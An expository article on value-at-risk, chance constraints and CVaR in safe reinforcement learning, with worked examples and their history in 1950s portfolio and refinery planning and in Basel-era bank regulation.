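# Value-at-risk and chance constraints in safe reinforcement learning, and their history in finance and medicine

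## What a value-at-risk limit says

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a percentile of loss. The 95 per cent VaR is the smallest level that a loss stays at or below with 95 per cent probability. A firm that caps this VaR at one million dollars accepts losses above one million as long as their probability is no more than 5 per cent. Engineers write the same requirement as a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a bad outcome. In *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) list finance, nuclear engineering, aerospace, materials science and military work among the fields that use VaR. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, who train computer programs to pursue a goal while keeping harm within limits, also use it, mostly under the name "chance constraint".

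### Agents, policies and total cost

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the method wherever judging a behaviour is easier than designing a good one. For example, a robot can be scored for reaching a door with one line of code, but it takes far more to write down the motor commands that get it there from any starting point and around any furniture.

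The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state (for the robot, its position and speed and the obstacles' positions), the agent takes an action, and the system moves to a new state. The move may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the choice may be random. A run is one sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Because the starting state, the policy's choices and the system's responses can be random, the same policy can produce many different runs.

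A second score measures safety. Each step has a cost, say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the total cost C is their sum over one run. C varies from run to run, so it has a probability distribution, and every limit below is a condition on that distribution. Many papers shrink later costs by a discount factor. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, omit the discount from their chance-constrained problem, reasoning that a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

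Ray and colleagues give two reasons for keeping cost separate from reward, rather than subtracting a penalty from the reward for each collision. First, nobody can work out before training which penalty yields the wanted degree of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns to behave unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a fixed penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does nothing to ensure safety while the agent is still learning. With a separate cost, the designer can state the limit directly, but must still decide which feature of the distribution of C it should apply to.

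### The four limits

Most work limits the mean. The expected-cost constraint is

E(C) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. An MDP with one or more such limits is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Ray and colleagues describe as the de facto standard. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put its popularity down to algebra. Expected costs add up over the steps of a run exactly as expected rewards do, so a weighted cost can go into the reward, and methods built for ordinary reinforcement learning still work. The drawback is that a low average is compatible with rare disasters. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, warn that in safety-critical settings the expected cost may be an unreliable index of safe behaviour.

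The chance constraint is

P(C ≤ d) ≥ α,

where α is the confidence level. The allowed violation probability is ε = 1 − α, so α = 0.95 lets the total cost exceed d in at most 5 per cent of cases. Setting α to 1 gives what Wachi and colleagues list as the "almost surely" constraint, under which the probability of exceeding the limit must be zero.

Value-at-risk at level α is

VaR(C) = min { z : P(C ≤ z) ≥ α }.

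The value-at-risk at level α is the smallest z for which the probability of a cost at or below z is at least α. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as commonly used levels.

The chance constraint holds exactly when VaR at level α is at most d. The proof takes two lines:

- If P(C ≤ d) ≥ α, then d is one of the levels z in the definition, and VaR, the smallest of those levels, is at most d.
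- If VaR ≤ d, then P(C ≤ d) ≥ P(C ≤ VaR) ≥ α.

A designer can therefore replace one form of the constraint with the other without changing which policies are allowed or which is best. *Case study background and problem formulations*, a worked example from finance, solves one portfolio problem with 10 positions and 1,000 scenarios, first under a cap on the probability of loss and then under the matching cap on VaR. The best estimated return is 0.001201852 both times. The theorem already implies that the two results should match, so the example is a fair check on the software.

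Chow and colleagues require that the probability of a cost at or above the limit d be small, while the definition here counts only costs strictly above it. A policy that costs exactly d in every run therefore satisfies the chance constraint as defined here but violates theirs. This difference vanishes for costs that vary continuously, but it can determine whether a policy satisfies the constraint when the cost is a count of collisions.

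The notation is also easy to misread because α has several meanings. Chow and colleagues use α for the confidence level in their CVaR problem, but a page later, in their chance-constrained problem, α is the cost limit and β the probability. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, use α for the small share in the tail, so they write 0.05 where others write 0.95.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean cost over the worst ε share of outcomes. The formula that works for every distribution is

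CVaR(C) = min over ν of { ν + E(max(C − ν, 0)) / (1 − α) }.

The number ν is a trial threshold. The second term is the average amount by which the cost exceeds ν, counted as zero when it does not, multiplied by 1/(1 − α). VaR is a value of ν that minimises the whole expression, so a single minimisation gives both VaR and CVaR. Acerbi and Tasche prove that this CVaR is the same quantity as their expected shortfall, which is a precise version of "average loss in the worst cases".

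### Two policies under the same limits

Suppose policy A has a cost of 0 with probability 0.96 and 100 with probability 0.04, while policy B has a cost of 10 with probability 0.9 and 25 with probability 0.1. Let d = 20 and α = 0.95.

The mean cost is 0.04 × 100 = 4 for policy A and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 25 = 11.5 for policy B. The limit requires the cost to stay at or below 20 with probability at least 0.95. A meets the limit with probability 0.96, while B falls short at 0.90. Comparing each policy's 95% VaR with 20 gives the same result. A's VaR is 0 because its cost is 0 with probability above 0.95, and B's is 25 because the cumulative probability reaches 0.95 only at that cost.

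CVaR here is the mean cost of the worst 50 runs in 1,000. Under A, about 40 of those cost 100 and the other 10 cost nothing, so their mean is 80. Under B, all 50 cost 25, so their mean is 25. The formula gives the same values, with ν = 0 giving 0 + 4/0.05 = 80 for A and ν = 25 giving 25 + 0 = 25 for B.

| Quantity | Policy A | Policy B | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 4 | 11.5 | at most 20 | both pass |
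| P(C ≤ 20) | 0.96 | 0.90 | at least 0.95 | A passes, B fails |
| VaR at 0.95 | 0 | 25 | at most 20 | A passes, B fails |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 80 | 25 | at most 30 | A fails, B passes |

The reversal in the last row depends on the looser CVaR limit of 30. CVaR is never below VaR at the same confidence level, so a policy that fails the chance constraint at d = 20 also fails a CVaR limit of 20. Both policies here fail that limit. Alexander and Baptista (2004) show that, for portfolios, a CVaR constraint is tighter than a VaR constraint with the same confidence level and bound. A designer who moves from VaR to CVaR and keeps the old number therefore makes the rule stricter, but raising the number as well changes which policies the rule favours.

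Whether A or B is safer depends on what a cost of 100 stands for. If every total above 20 means the same thing, such as a crashed robot, the size of the excess doesn't matter, and A is safer because it crashes less often. Chow and colleagues recommend VaR for this situation, where there is a well-defined failure state. If the cost measures harm that keeps growing, A has the bad tail, but VaR doesn't reflect it, since A's VaR would still be 0 if the cost of 100 were a million.

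Whether a policy passes also depends on α, and with VaR a small change in α can change the result. At α = 0.90 both policies pass the chance constraint, because B's VaR drops to 10. At α = 0.97 both fail, because A's VaR jumps to 100. Under the CVaR limit of 30, B passes at all three levels with a CVaR of 25, while A fails with CVaRs of 40, 80 and 100 as α increases.

Common verbal definitions of CVaR give the wrong value for policy A. "The mean of the losses above VaR" gives 100, since 100 is the only cost above 0. "The mean of the losses at or above VaR" gives 4, since no run costs less than 0, and A would then meet the limit of 30. Sarykalin and colleagues call these two quantities the upper and the lower CVaR, and define CVaR itself as a weighted average of VaR and the upper CVaR: here 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80. Rockafellar and Uryasev used the first wording in 1999 and avoided the problem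 by assuming that the loss distribution has no jumps. In reinforcement learning that assumption often fails, because a cost that counts collisions or falls takes only whole-number values.

### What the probability ranges over

None of the formulas above depends on what the probability is a probability *of*. They need only a collection of cases, a weight for each case and a cost for each case. The 0.96 and 0.04 of policy A could describe at least six different situations:

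- Runs of one fixed system. About 4 runs in 100 cost 100, and the rest cost nothing. Wachi and colleagues define the probability this way, over the random sequences of states and actions that a policy produces in a given MDP.
- Possible models of the system. An engineer who does not know how slippery the floor is gives weight 0.96 to models in which the policy never incurs a cost and 0.04 to models in which every run costs 100. On the real floor, one or the other is true.
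- Training data sets. A learning algorithm turns data into a policy, and 96 data sets in 100 would lead it to a harmless one. The figure describes the algorithm. The policy that came out of the one data set actually collected is either harmless or not.
- Patients. Four people in 100 bear the full cost of a treatment, possibly the same four each time they receive it. A doctor who can recognise them beforehand can spare them.
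- Moments in time. The system is in its bad condition for 4 per cent of the time, perhaps in every single run.
- Parts of an organ. A radiotherapy plan gives 4 per cent of the organ's volume a dose of 100 and the remainder none. Here the "probability" is a share of tissue, and nothing about it need be random.

The difference between the first two shows when the policy runs repeatedly, say 100 times. If the 0.04 refers to independent runs, the chance that none of the 100 goes wrong is 0.96 to the power of 100, or about 1.7 per cent. If it refers to models, that chance is still 96 per cent, but there is a 4 per cent chance that all 100 runs go wrong. Both cases have the same expected number of bad runs, 4, and the same mean cost per run, and a chance constraint on a single run does not distinguish them. The difference matters to a warehouse that can repair one robot a week but cannot replace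 a whole fleet. Testing the policy on the real floor would soon resolve the uncertainty about models, but it would not remove the chance variation between runs.

A limit that applies to each step separately is much weaker than one that covers the whole run. If every step is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a run of 100 steps is safe throughout with a probability of only about 0.37. A joint chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong at any point in the run, and Wachi and colleagues include this version among the common formulations.

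Even within reinforcement learning, "over runs" can mean several things. Chow and colleagues start every run from the same state. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that places obstacles at random at the start of each run. A 5 per cent violation rate there could come from occasional bad luck in every layout, or from 5 layouts in 100 in which the robot always fails. One of the two methods of Montenegro and colleagues also makes the policy random. It draws new policy parameters before each run, and the limit applies to an average over those draws. Some of the policies can therefore break the limit even when the average meets it.

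The period over which cost is counted also varies. In the definitions above, C comes from runs of one given policy. Ray and colleagues also ask for the cost rate, which is the average cost over all of training, because tests of the finished policy leave out the harm the agent did while learning.

A designer can treat uncertainty about models separately from variation between runs, by requiring that for at least 95 per cent of the models, by weight, the probability of exceeding d over runs be at most 0.05. Neither this two-level rule nor the pooled limit, which averages over models and runs together, implies the other, though a summary could describe both as "safe with 95 per cent probability". The two-level rule allows certain failure in 5 per cent of the models and a 5 per cent failure rate in the others, which gives a pooled rate of 9.75 per cent. A pooled limit of 5 per cent allows a failure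 rate of 5.1 per cent in 98 per cent of the models, which the two-level rule forbids.

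## The first probability limits: portfolio choice and refinery planning in the 1950s

Economists and planners set limits on the probability of a bad outcome long before anyone trained a learning agent under such a limit. The economist Andrew D. Roy published "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" in *Econometrica* in July 1952. Six years later, "Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents" (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) addressed the scheduling of heating oil. In both papers, the probability is taken over the possible outcomes of one plan, and the planner treats the mean and spread of those outcomes as known.

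### Roy's disaster level

Roy's investor names a return d, the disaster level, and gives high priority to not falling below it. The investor knows the mean m and the standard deviation σ of each portfolio's return R, but not the full distribution, and so cannot calculate the probability of disaster. Roy used an upper bound on it instead, which follows from Chebyshev's inequality:

P(R ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (m − d)², for d below m.

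The bound follows from the definition of the variance σ² as the average squared distance between R and m. Every return at or below d lies at least m − d from the mean, so its squared distance is at least (m − d)². If such returns have probability p, they contribute at least p(m − d)² to the average, and the other returns cannot reduce it. Therefore p(m − d)² ≤ σ², and dividing by (m − d)² gives the bound.

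The bound is smallest when (m − d)/σ is largest, so Roy's rule is to choose the portfolio whose mean is the most standard deviations above the disaster level d. Rubinstein (2006), in *A history of the theory of investments*, compares this ratio to the Sharpe ratio, which investors now use to measure return relative to risk.

For an asset with a mean return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, a disaster level of −30 per cent is two standard deviations below the mean, so Roy's bound on the probability of disaster is 0.25. If returns follow a normal distribution, the actual probability is about 0.023, less than a tenth of the bound. But an asset that loses 30 per cent one year in five and gains 20 per cent in the other four has the same mean and standard deviation, and its probability of disaster is 0.20. That is the highest probability possible with this mean and standard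 deviation, by Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's that some learning algorithms use. When the disaster level is less than one standard deviation below the mean, Roy's bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

The looseness of the bound matters little for choosing between portfolios because, as Rubinstein points out, Roy's rule also minimises the probability of disaster itself under a normal distribution. Suppose a cautious portfolio has a mean of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 10. It lies 3.6 standard deviations above disaster, against 2 for the bolder portfolio just described, so it is safer under either calculation. Its probability of disaster is at most 0.077 under Chebyshev and 0.00016 under the normal distribution. This difference matters to an investor who must keep the probability below 5 per cent, because only the normal calculation shows that the portfolio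 meets the limit.

Roy was not the first to quantify a portfolio's risk. Holton (2002), in *History of Value-at-Risk*, suggests that the first published value-at-risk measure may be a 1945 example by Leavens, with ten bonds that each independently either pay $1,000 or default. Holton's definition of value-at-risk is broad enough to include the standard deviation, which he reports as $948.69 for Leavens's example. That figure implies a default probability of one in ten. The 95th percentile of the loss in face value would then be $3,000, because the probability of two or fewer defaults is only 0.93. By the narrower definition used here, Leavens did not calculate a VaR.

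Harry Markowitz had published a theory of portfolio choice in March 1952, using the same formula for a portfolio's variance as Roy. He let each investor choose a balance between mean and variance, whereas Roy's disaster level determines a single portfolio. Markowitz later wrote that Roy "can claim an equal share" of the title of father of modern portfolio theory.

### Fixing the probability instead

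Roy's rule minimises the bound on the probability of disaster rather than setting a limit on that probability. Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, fixed both the disaster level and the allowed probability, and maximised the mean return among the portfolios that met this limit. Kataoka, in 1963, fixed only the probability and maximised the return that the portfolio falls below with that probability. Since a loss is a negative return, Kataoka's rule minimises VaR.

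The three rules can lead to different choices. The table applies them to the two portfolios above, assuming normally distributed returns and an allowed probability of 5 per cent.

| Rule | Fixed in advance | Aim | Bold portfolio | Cautious portfolio | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy | Disaster at −30% | Most standard deviations above disaster | 2 | 3.6 | Cautious |
| Telser | Disaster at −30%, probability 5% | Highest mean | 10% | 6% | Bold |
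| Kataoka | Probability 5% | Highest 5th percentile of return | −22.9% | −10.5% | Cautious |

A chance-constrained problem in safe reinforcement learning has the same form as Telser's, but it uses expected reward in place of mean return and limits the probability that total cost exceeds d. In this example, both portfolios satisfy the limit, so it does not affect the choice. If the investor does not trust the normal distribution and uses Chebyshev's bound instead, neither portfolio satisfies the limit.

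Economists soon found cases that Roy's rule handles badly. Jansen et al. (2000), in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, recount that the rule becomes degenerate when the disaster level is below the riskless rate. If a government bill pays a certain 3 per cent and disaster means a return below −10 per cent, the bill has no chance of disaster, so Roy's investor buys nothing else. Telser's investor, allowed a 5 per cent probability of disaster, can mix the bill with the bold portfolio. A share w in the bold portfolio gives a mean return of 3 + 7w per cent and a standard deviation of 20w per cent. Under a normal distribution, the limit allows w up to about 0.5, or half the investor's money.

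Jansen et al. also report Arzac and Bawa's 1977 objection that the original rule can fail to rank assets even when one is plainly better. Suppose asset X returns 0 or 2 per cent with equal probability, and asset Y returns 3 or 13 per cent. Neither can fall to the disaster level of −30 per cent, so the probability of disaster is zero for both and cannot be used to rank them. Roy's ratio is 31 for X and 7.6 for Y, so it wrongly favours X, which always returns less. Maximising the mean under a probability limit avoids this mistake, and Jansen et al. call portfolio choice under VaR essentially the same problem as that of Arzac and Bawa's safety-first investor.

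### Heating oil and the normal conversion

Charnes, Cooper and Symonds came to the subject through an industrial problem, scheduling heating-oil production when demand depends on the weather. Symonds worked at the Esso Standard Oil Company, and Charnes and Cooper were academics. The schedule also had to divide production among refineries, allow for the other products of the same process, fit within the available storage and keep minimum supplies on hand.

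Planners already had linear programming, a method for finding the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of linear conditions. It needs a definite number for demand. Madansky (1960), in *Use of the "expected value solution" in linear programming under uncertainty*, examined using either the expected value or a pessimistic estimate. If demand has a symmetric distribution with mean 100, a stock of 100 runs short about half the time. A pessimistic estimate avoids most shortages, but the planner has no rule for how pessimistic to be. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, describe a similar choice in control, where designers have traditionally planned for either the average or the worst case.

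A chance constraint lets the planner choose a point between these two. Suppose demand D follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the stock s must cover it with probability at least α. Subtracting μ and dividing by σ turns D into a standard normal variable Z, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

P(D ≤ s) = P(Z ≤ (s − μ)/σ) ≥ α.

Let z be the α-percentile of Z, which is 1.645 for α = 0.95. The condition holds exactly when (s − μ)/σ is at least z, that is, when

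s ≥ μ + zσ.

This is now an ordinary condition on s, with no probability in it. With a mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the stock must be at least 100 + 1.645 × 20, or about 133. Raising the cover to 99 per cent requires a stock of about 147, and raising it to 99.9 per cent requires about 162. Planners use the term "certainty equivalent", which appears in the 1958 title, for a fixed number that can replace a random one.

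The same conversion works when the decision changes the spread. An investor who puts shares x₁ and x₂ of the money into two uncorrelated assets has a portfolio variance of x₁²σ₁² + x₂²σ₂². If each asset has a mean return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 20, putting all the money into one gives a 95 per cent VaR of −10 + 32.9 = 22.9 per cent. Splitting the money equally reduces the standard deviation to 14.1 and the VaR to about 13.3. The constraint still has the form "mean plus z times standard deviation", but the standard deviation is now the square root of a quadratic function of x₁ and x₂, so linear programming alone can no longer solve the problem.

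### Plans that respond to what happens

A refinery sets its production each month after seeing the previous month's demand. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, therefore look for decision rules, which specify how much to produce given what the planner has observed so far. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy. In their method, the planner first works out the best probability distributions for the quantities in the plan, then looks for decision rules that come as close as possible to producing them. The planner might consider only linear rules, such as producing a fixed quantity plus some fraction of last month's demand.

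Rules of this kind can greatly reduce the stock a planner needs. Suppose monthly demands are independent, each with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and customers wait when oil runs out. If the planner fixes a year's production in advance, it must cover the total demand of twelve months, which has a mean of 1,200 and a standard deviation of 20 × √12, or about 69. A 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in the last month then requires total production of about 1,314, a margin of 114 above the mean. If the planner instead starts with 133 and each month produces what customers ordered the month before, every month begins with 133. This gives the same 95 per cent chance with a margin of 33 above the monthly mean.

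### Separate limits and joint limits

Charnes and Cooper's form gives each requirement its own probability. As with separate limits on the steps of a run, the guarantee for the whole is weaker. In the example just given, a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a shortage each month leaves only about a 54 per cent chance of avoiding one all year. If each shortage means a single expensive delivery, the planner may care only about how often shortages happen. The yearly figure is the relevant one if a customer would leave for good after the first shortage.

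If demand is independent from month to month, a 95 per cent chance of no shortage all year requires about a 99.57 per cent chance of avoiding a shortage each month, which takes a starting stock of about 153. If instead the same weather fixed demand in all twelve months, a shortage in one month would mean a shortage in every month, and a stock of 133 would be enough. A planner who knows nothing about how the months are related can divide the allowed 5 per cent equally among them. The probability of at least one shortage is never more than the sum of the monthly probabilities, so limiting the probability of a shortage to 0.05/12 in each month is always sufficient. This takes only about 0.2 more stock than the exact answer under independence.

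Joint limits also let the planner divide the risk unequally. If two depots share an allowance of 5 per cent, each could take 2.5 per cent, or the first could take 4 per cent and the second 1 per cent, which makes sense if storage is much cheaper at the second.

In the 1960s, researchers worked on joint constraints, which set a minimum probability that every depot has enough stock. For two depots with independent demands, this probability is the product F₁(s₁) × F₂(s₂), where each F is the probability that one depot's stock s covers its demand. The product is generally not concave, and without concavity the standard methods of the time could not guarantee that a plan with no better neighbour was the best overall. Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum log F₁(s₁) + log F₂(s₂), which is concave for the normal and many other distributions. The transformed constraint allows exactly the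 same stocks. Taking logarithms does not help with every joint constraint, and some remain hard to solve.

### Two objections and the replies to them

The conversion to mean plus z times standard deviation requires knowing the distribution. A stock of 133 gives 95 per cent cover under the normal distribution, but if only the mean and standard deviation are known, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 63 per cent.

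*Safety-First Rules under Chance-Constrained Linear Programming* addressed this objection by adding Roy's approach to the planners' method. It used Chebyshev-type inequalities to look for tolerance levels that depend relatively little on the distribution. In the heating-oil example, requiring σ²/(s − μ)² to be at most 0.05 gives a stock of about 189. The margin above mean demand rises from 33 to 89, which is much more than necessary if demand is close to normal.

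Another reply was to replace the normal distribution with one that never takes negative values. *Chance-Constrained Linear Programming with Chi-Square Type Deviates* (1972) used chi-square and related distributions. If demand for oil has a mean of 100, the normal distribution gives negative demand a negligible probability when the standard deviation is 20, but a probability of more than 10 per cent when it is 80, although demand for oil cannot be negative.

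Both replies still require estimates of the mean and the standard deviation. Roy accepted, as Holton notes, that these must be "estimated from information about the past". If the true standard deviation is 25 and the planner believes it is 20, a stock of 133 covers normally distributed demand only about 91 per cent of the time. Chebyshev's bound is also guaranteed only when the standard deviation is right.

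The other objection, already seen in policy A, is that a chance constraint ignores the size of a violation. Under the normal distribution this matters little, because the mean and standard deviation also determine how large the shortages are. A stock of 133 runs short in 5 per cent of months, by about 8 units on average. If demand is instead 95 in most months and 179 in the coldest 6 per cent, the mean and standard deviation are still almost exactly 100 and 20. A stock of 133 then covers 94 per cent of months, almost as many as before, but the shortage in the remaining months is 46 units, more than five times as large.

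In his 1959 book on portfolio selection, Markowitz considered the probability of loss alongside measures that, unlike it, depend on the size of losses, including the expected loss and the maximum loss. He recommended semivariance, an average of squared shortfalls, which penalises large losses more than small ones.

Planners could also put a price on the shortage. In a two-stage problem, which Madansky related to the one-stage version, the planner makes a first decision, sees the demand and then pays to correct the result. Suppose oil costs 1 per unit in advance and p per unit in an emergency, and leftover oil is worthless. One more unit of stock costs 1 and saves p whenever demand D exceeds the stock s, so the expected cost is lowest when P(D > s) = 1/p. A planner who chooses 95 per cent cover is acting as if emergency oil cost 20 times the normal price, and one who chooses 99 per cent is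 acting as if it cost 100 times the normal price. With a stated price, a shortage of 46 units costs 46 times as much as a shortage of one. But the planner has to set that price, which may be no easier than choosing a probability when a shortage could leave a customer without heat in January.

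## How banks compute value-at-risk and what it misses

Roy's investor already knew the mean and standard deviation of every portfolio, but a bank has to estimate such figures every evening for a trading book that may hold thousands of shares, bonds, currencies and options. The book's value-at-risk summarizes its risk in one number.

### From positions to a percentile

A bank starts by listing what it holds at the close of trading. It then chooses risk factors, the market prices and rates that determine the value of those holdings: share prices, interest rates, exchange rates, commodity prices and, for options, the volatility of each. Many bonds depend on the same few interest rates, so there can be far fewer factors than positions. The bank also picks a horizon, often one day, and a confidence level, often 99 per cent. It assumes that its holdings do not change during the horizon.

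What remains is to find the distribution of losses, and banks use three methods for this.

The normal approximation treats changes in the risk factors as normally distributed and the portfolio's value as a linear function of them. The loss is then also normal, so the refinery planners' conversion applies. Suppose a bank holds 10 million dollars of shares whose daily return has a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of 1 per cent, or 100,000 dollars. The 99th percentile of a standard normal variable is 2.326, so the one-day VaR at the 99 per cent level is about 233,000 dollars.

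With several positions the bank also needs correlations. If a second position has the same standard deviation of 100,000 dollars, the standard deviation of the two together is

√(100,000² + 100,000² + 2ρ × 100,000²),

where ρ is the correlation between them. The VaR is 329,000 dollars if the positions are uncorrelated, 403,000 at a correlation of 0.5 and 465,000, twice the single figure, if they always move together.

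Historical simulation makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The bank takes the changes in all its risk factors on each of, say, the last 500 trading days, applies each day's changes to today's holdings, and sorts the 500 resulting losses. The 99 per cent VaR is the sixth-largest loss, since at least 495 of the 500 must be at or below it. Because each day's changes are applied together, the method preserves how the markets moved in relation to each other that day. But it can't produce a change in any risk factor larger than those in the window, and a bad day drops out of the calculation all at once when it becomes 501 trading days old.

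In Monte Carlo simulation, the bank specifies a joint distribution for the risk factors, draws perhaps 10,000 sets of changes from it, and revalues every position for each set. This suits options, whose value does not move in proportion to the price of the underlying share. The method takes a lot of computing time, and the result still depends on the distribution the bank assumed.

All three methods rely on past data, either directly or through estimated volatilities, and the choice of period can matter as much as the choice of method. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23 per cent. For a position with a daily standard deviation of 1 per cent, a loss of that size is about ten times the 99 per cent VaR under the normal approximation. A historical simulation run the evening before on 500 ordinary days would have included no loss close to that size.

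### How VaR became the standard

Before VaR, banks controlled trading with many separate limits. Rowe (2013), in *Risk Management Beyond VaR*, recalls limits on total bond positions adjusted for their sensitivity to interest rates, on mismatches at different maturities, on exposure to any one issuer, and on several sensitivities of each group of options. Risk committees kept receiving requests for higher limits without knowing how much risk the existing ones allowed. VaR expressed risk in dollars, so banks could compare the risk of a bond desk with that of an options desk. Rowe calls it the first effective means of communication between traders and general management.

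J.P. Morgan built such a system after its chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, asked for a daily one-page report on the whole firm's risk. Accounts of when the bank released its method, RiskMetrics, to outsiders give dates from 1992 to 1995. MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics*, published by the business that J.P. Morgan's system became, gives the date as October 1994. The release consisted of a fifty-page technical document and a free data set of volatilities and correlations for roughly twenty markets. The data probably mattered as much as the document, since a small bank could do the arithmetic above but might not have been able to estimate the correlations.

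RiskMetrics gave recent days more weight than old ones. In its best-known daily version, the new variance estimate is 0.94 times the previous estimate plus 0.06 times the square of the latest return. If the standard deviation is 1 per cent and the market falls by 4 per cent, the new variance is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 16 = 1.9, and the standard deviation rises to 1.38 per cent. The VaR of the 10 million dollar position rises overnight from 233,000 to 321,000 dollars, although the bank has not traded.

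Regulators made VaR, already a popular tool, part of the capital rules. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors, proposed a fixed formula for market risk in April 1993. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and in April 1995 the Committee proposed allowing this. The final text, *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (Basel Committee, 1996), is dated 4 January 1996, and national authorities had until the end of 1997 to apply it. In the United States, the three banking agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), published their joint final rule on 6 September 1996 (OCC, 1996).

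The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) lists the main requirements. A bank using its own model must compute VaR every day at the 99th percentile, for a ten-trading-day price shock, using at least one year of data. The Committee let banks convert a one-day figure to ten days. If daily returns are independent and have the same standard deviation, the ten-day standard deviation is √10 times the daily one, so a one-day figure of 233,000 dollars becomes about 736,000.

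The Committee preferred one year of data as a compromise between a short window, which can give a very low VaR after a calm spell, and a long one, which responds slowly when markets change. Banks could weight recent days more heavily only if the "effective" period remained at least a year. The RiskMetrics decay factor of 0.94 puts about 90 per cent of the weight on the last 37 trading days.

In another concession to banks, the final rules let them use estimated correlations between interest rates, exchange rates, shares and commodities if their supervisors were satisfied with the estimates. The 1995 proposal would have required banks to add up the separate VaRs for these categories. If losses in two categories are normally distributed and uncorrelated, using correlations means that VaRs of 3 million and 4 million dollars combine to 5 million rather than 7 million. The Committee said it made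 this change to encourage banks to diversify.

### VaR as a limit

Banks use VaR as a constraint on each trading desk. A desk with a one-day VaR limit of 500,000 dollars can hold about 21.5 million dollars of the shares in the example. If the shares' standard deviation doubles to 2 per cent, the desk can hold only 10.7 million dollars under the same limit, so a desk that was at its limit must sell half its holding or ask for an exception. The limit is therefore tightest when markets are turbulent and other desks under similar limits may also be selling.

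For the bank as a whole, the constraint works through capital, the shareholders' funds and similar resources that can absorb losses. Under the 1996 rules the charge was the higher of two amounts:

- the previous day's ten-day VaR;
- three times the average of that VaR over the preceding sixty business days.

A steady VaR of 736,000 dollars gives a charge of 2.2 million, more than a fifth of the value of the position. Because of the averaging, the charge changes slowly. If a bank doubled its position, the average would rise by only a sixtieth after one day, and the charge would take sixty business days to double.

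Many banks objected to the factor of three, and some argued that their models were too precise to need it. The Basel Committee replied that the factor was needed to turn a daily estimate into a cushion against losses that build up over a long period. It also listed weaknesses in the models. Real price changes have fatter tails than the normal distribution, and volatilities and correlations can shift abruptly. Models use end-of-day positions, so they miss risks that traders take on and close within the day. They also handle exceptional events poorly and often use simplified methods to value options. The committee thus acknowledged that the 99 per cent in the rules was a modelled probability, which could be wrong.

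Supervisors check a bank's VaR by backtesting. Each day the bank compares its one-day VaR with the profit or loss that followed and counts an exception if the loss was larger. A correct 99 per cent VaR should give 2.5 exceptions on average in 250 trading days. In a companion paper to the amendment, the Committee divided the possible exception counts into three zones and raised the multiplier as exceptions accumulated.

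| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

The boundaries allow for the limited evidence that 250 days provide. If exceptions are independent and the model is right, the bank still has a 10.8 per cent chance of five or more exceptions, which is why the yellow zone calls for judgement as well as a penalty. A red-zone result is stronger evidence of a faulty model, because a correct one produces ten or more exceptions only about once in 4,000 such periods. The test also often misses faulty models. A model whose "99 per cent" VaR is really a 98 per cent VaR, with twice the permitted rate of exceptions, stays in the green zone 44 per cent of the time.

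Like VaR itself, the test ignores how far a loss exceeds the threshold. Rowe objects to calling VaR the "worst case loss" and proposes "the minimum twice-a-year loss" instead, because a bank should expect to lose at least that much on two or three days a year.

A trader can exploit a test that ignores the size of losses. Suppose a trader sells, for 20,000 dollars, a contract that pays the buyer 5 million if the market falls by more than 3 per cent tomorrow. If the market's daily returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the probability of such a fall is 0.135 per cent. A 99 per cent VaR leaves out the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, so the contract's VaR is minus 20,000 dollars, a gain. A trader who sells one every day would cause an exception about once in three years and would usually pass the backtest. Rowe describes a milder form of this, in which traders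 systematically sell options that pay out only after large price moves, and notes that standard VaR results often fail to reveal it.

His remedy is to add three kinds of stress test. The bank can replay past crises, such as the 1987 crash or Russia's default in 1998. Nobody can dismiss these as impossible, but they may have nothing to do with the bank's current positions. It can also search for the market moves that would hurt those positions most, which would immediately reveal the 5 million dollar contract. Or its staff can imagine a political or economic shock and work out the consequences. None of these tests gives a probability, so they can't replace the 99 per cent in a chance constraint.

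### When two loans look riskier than one

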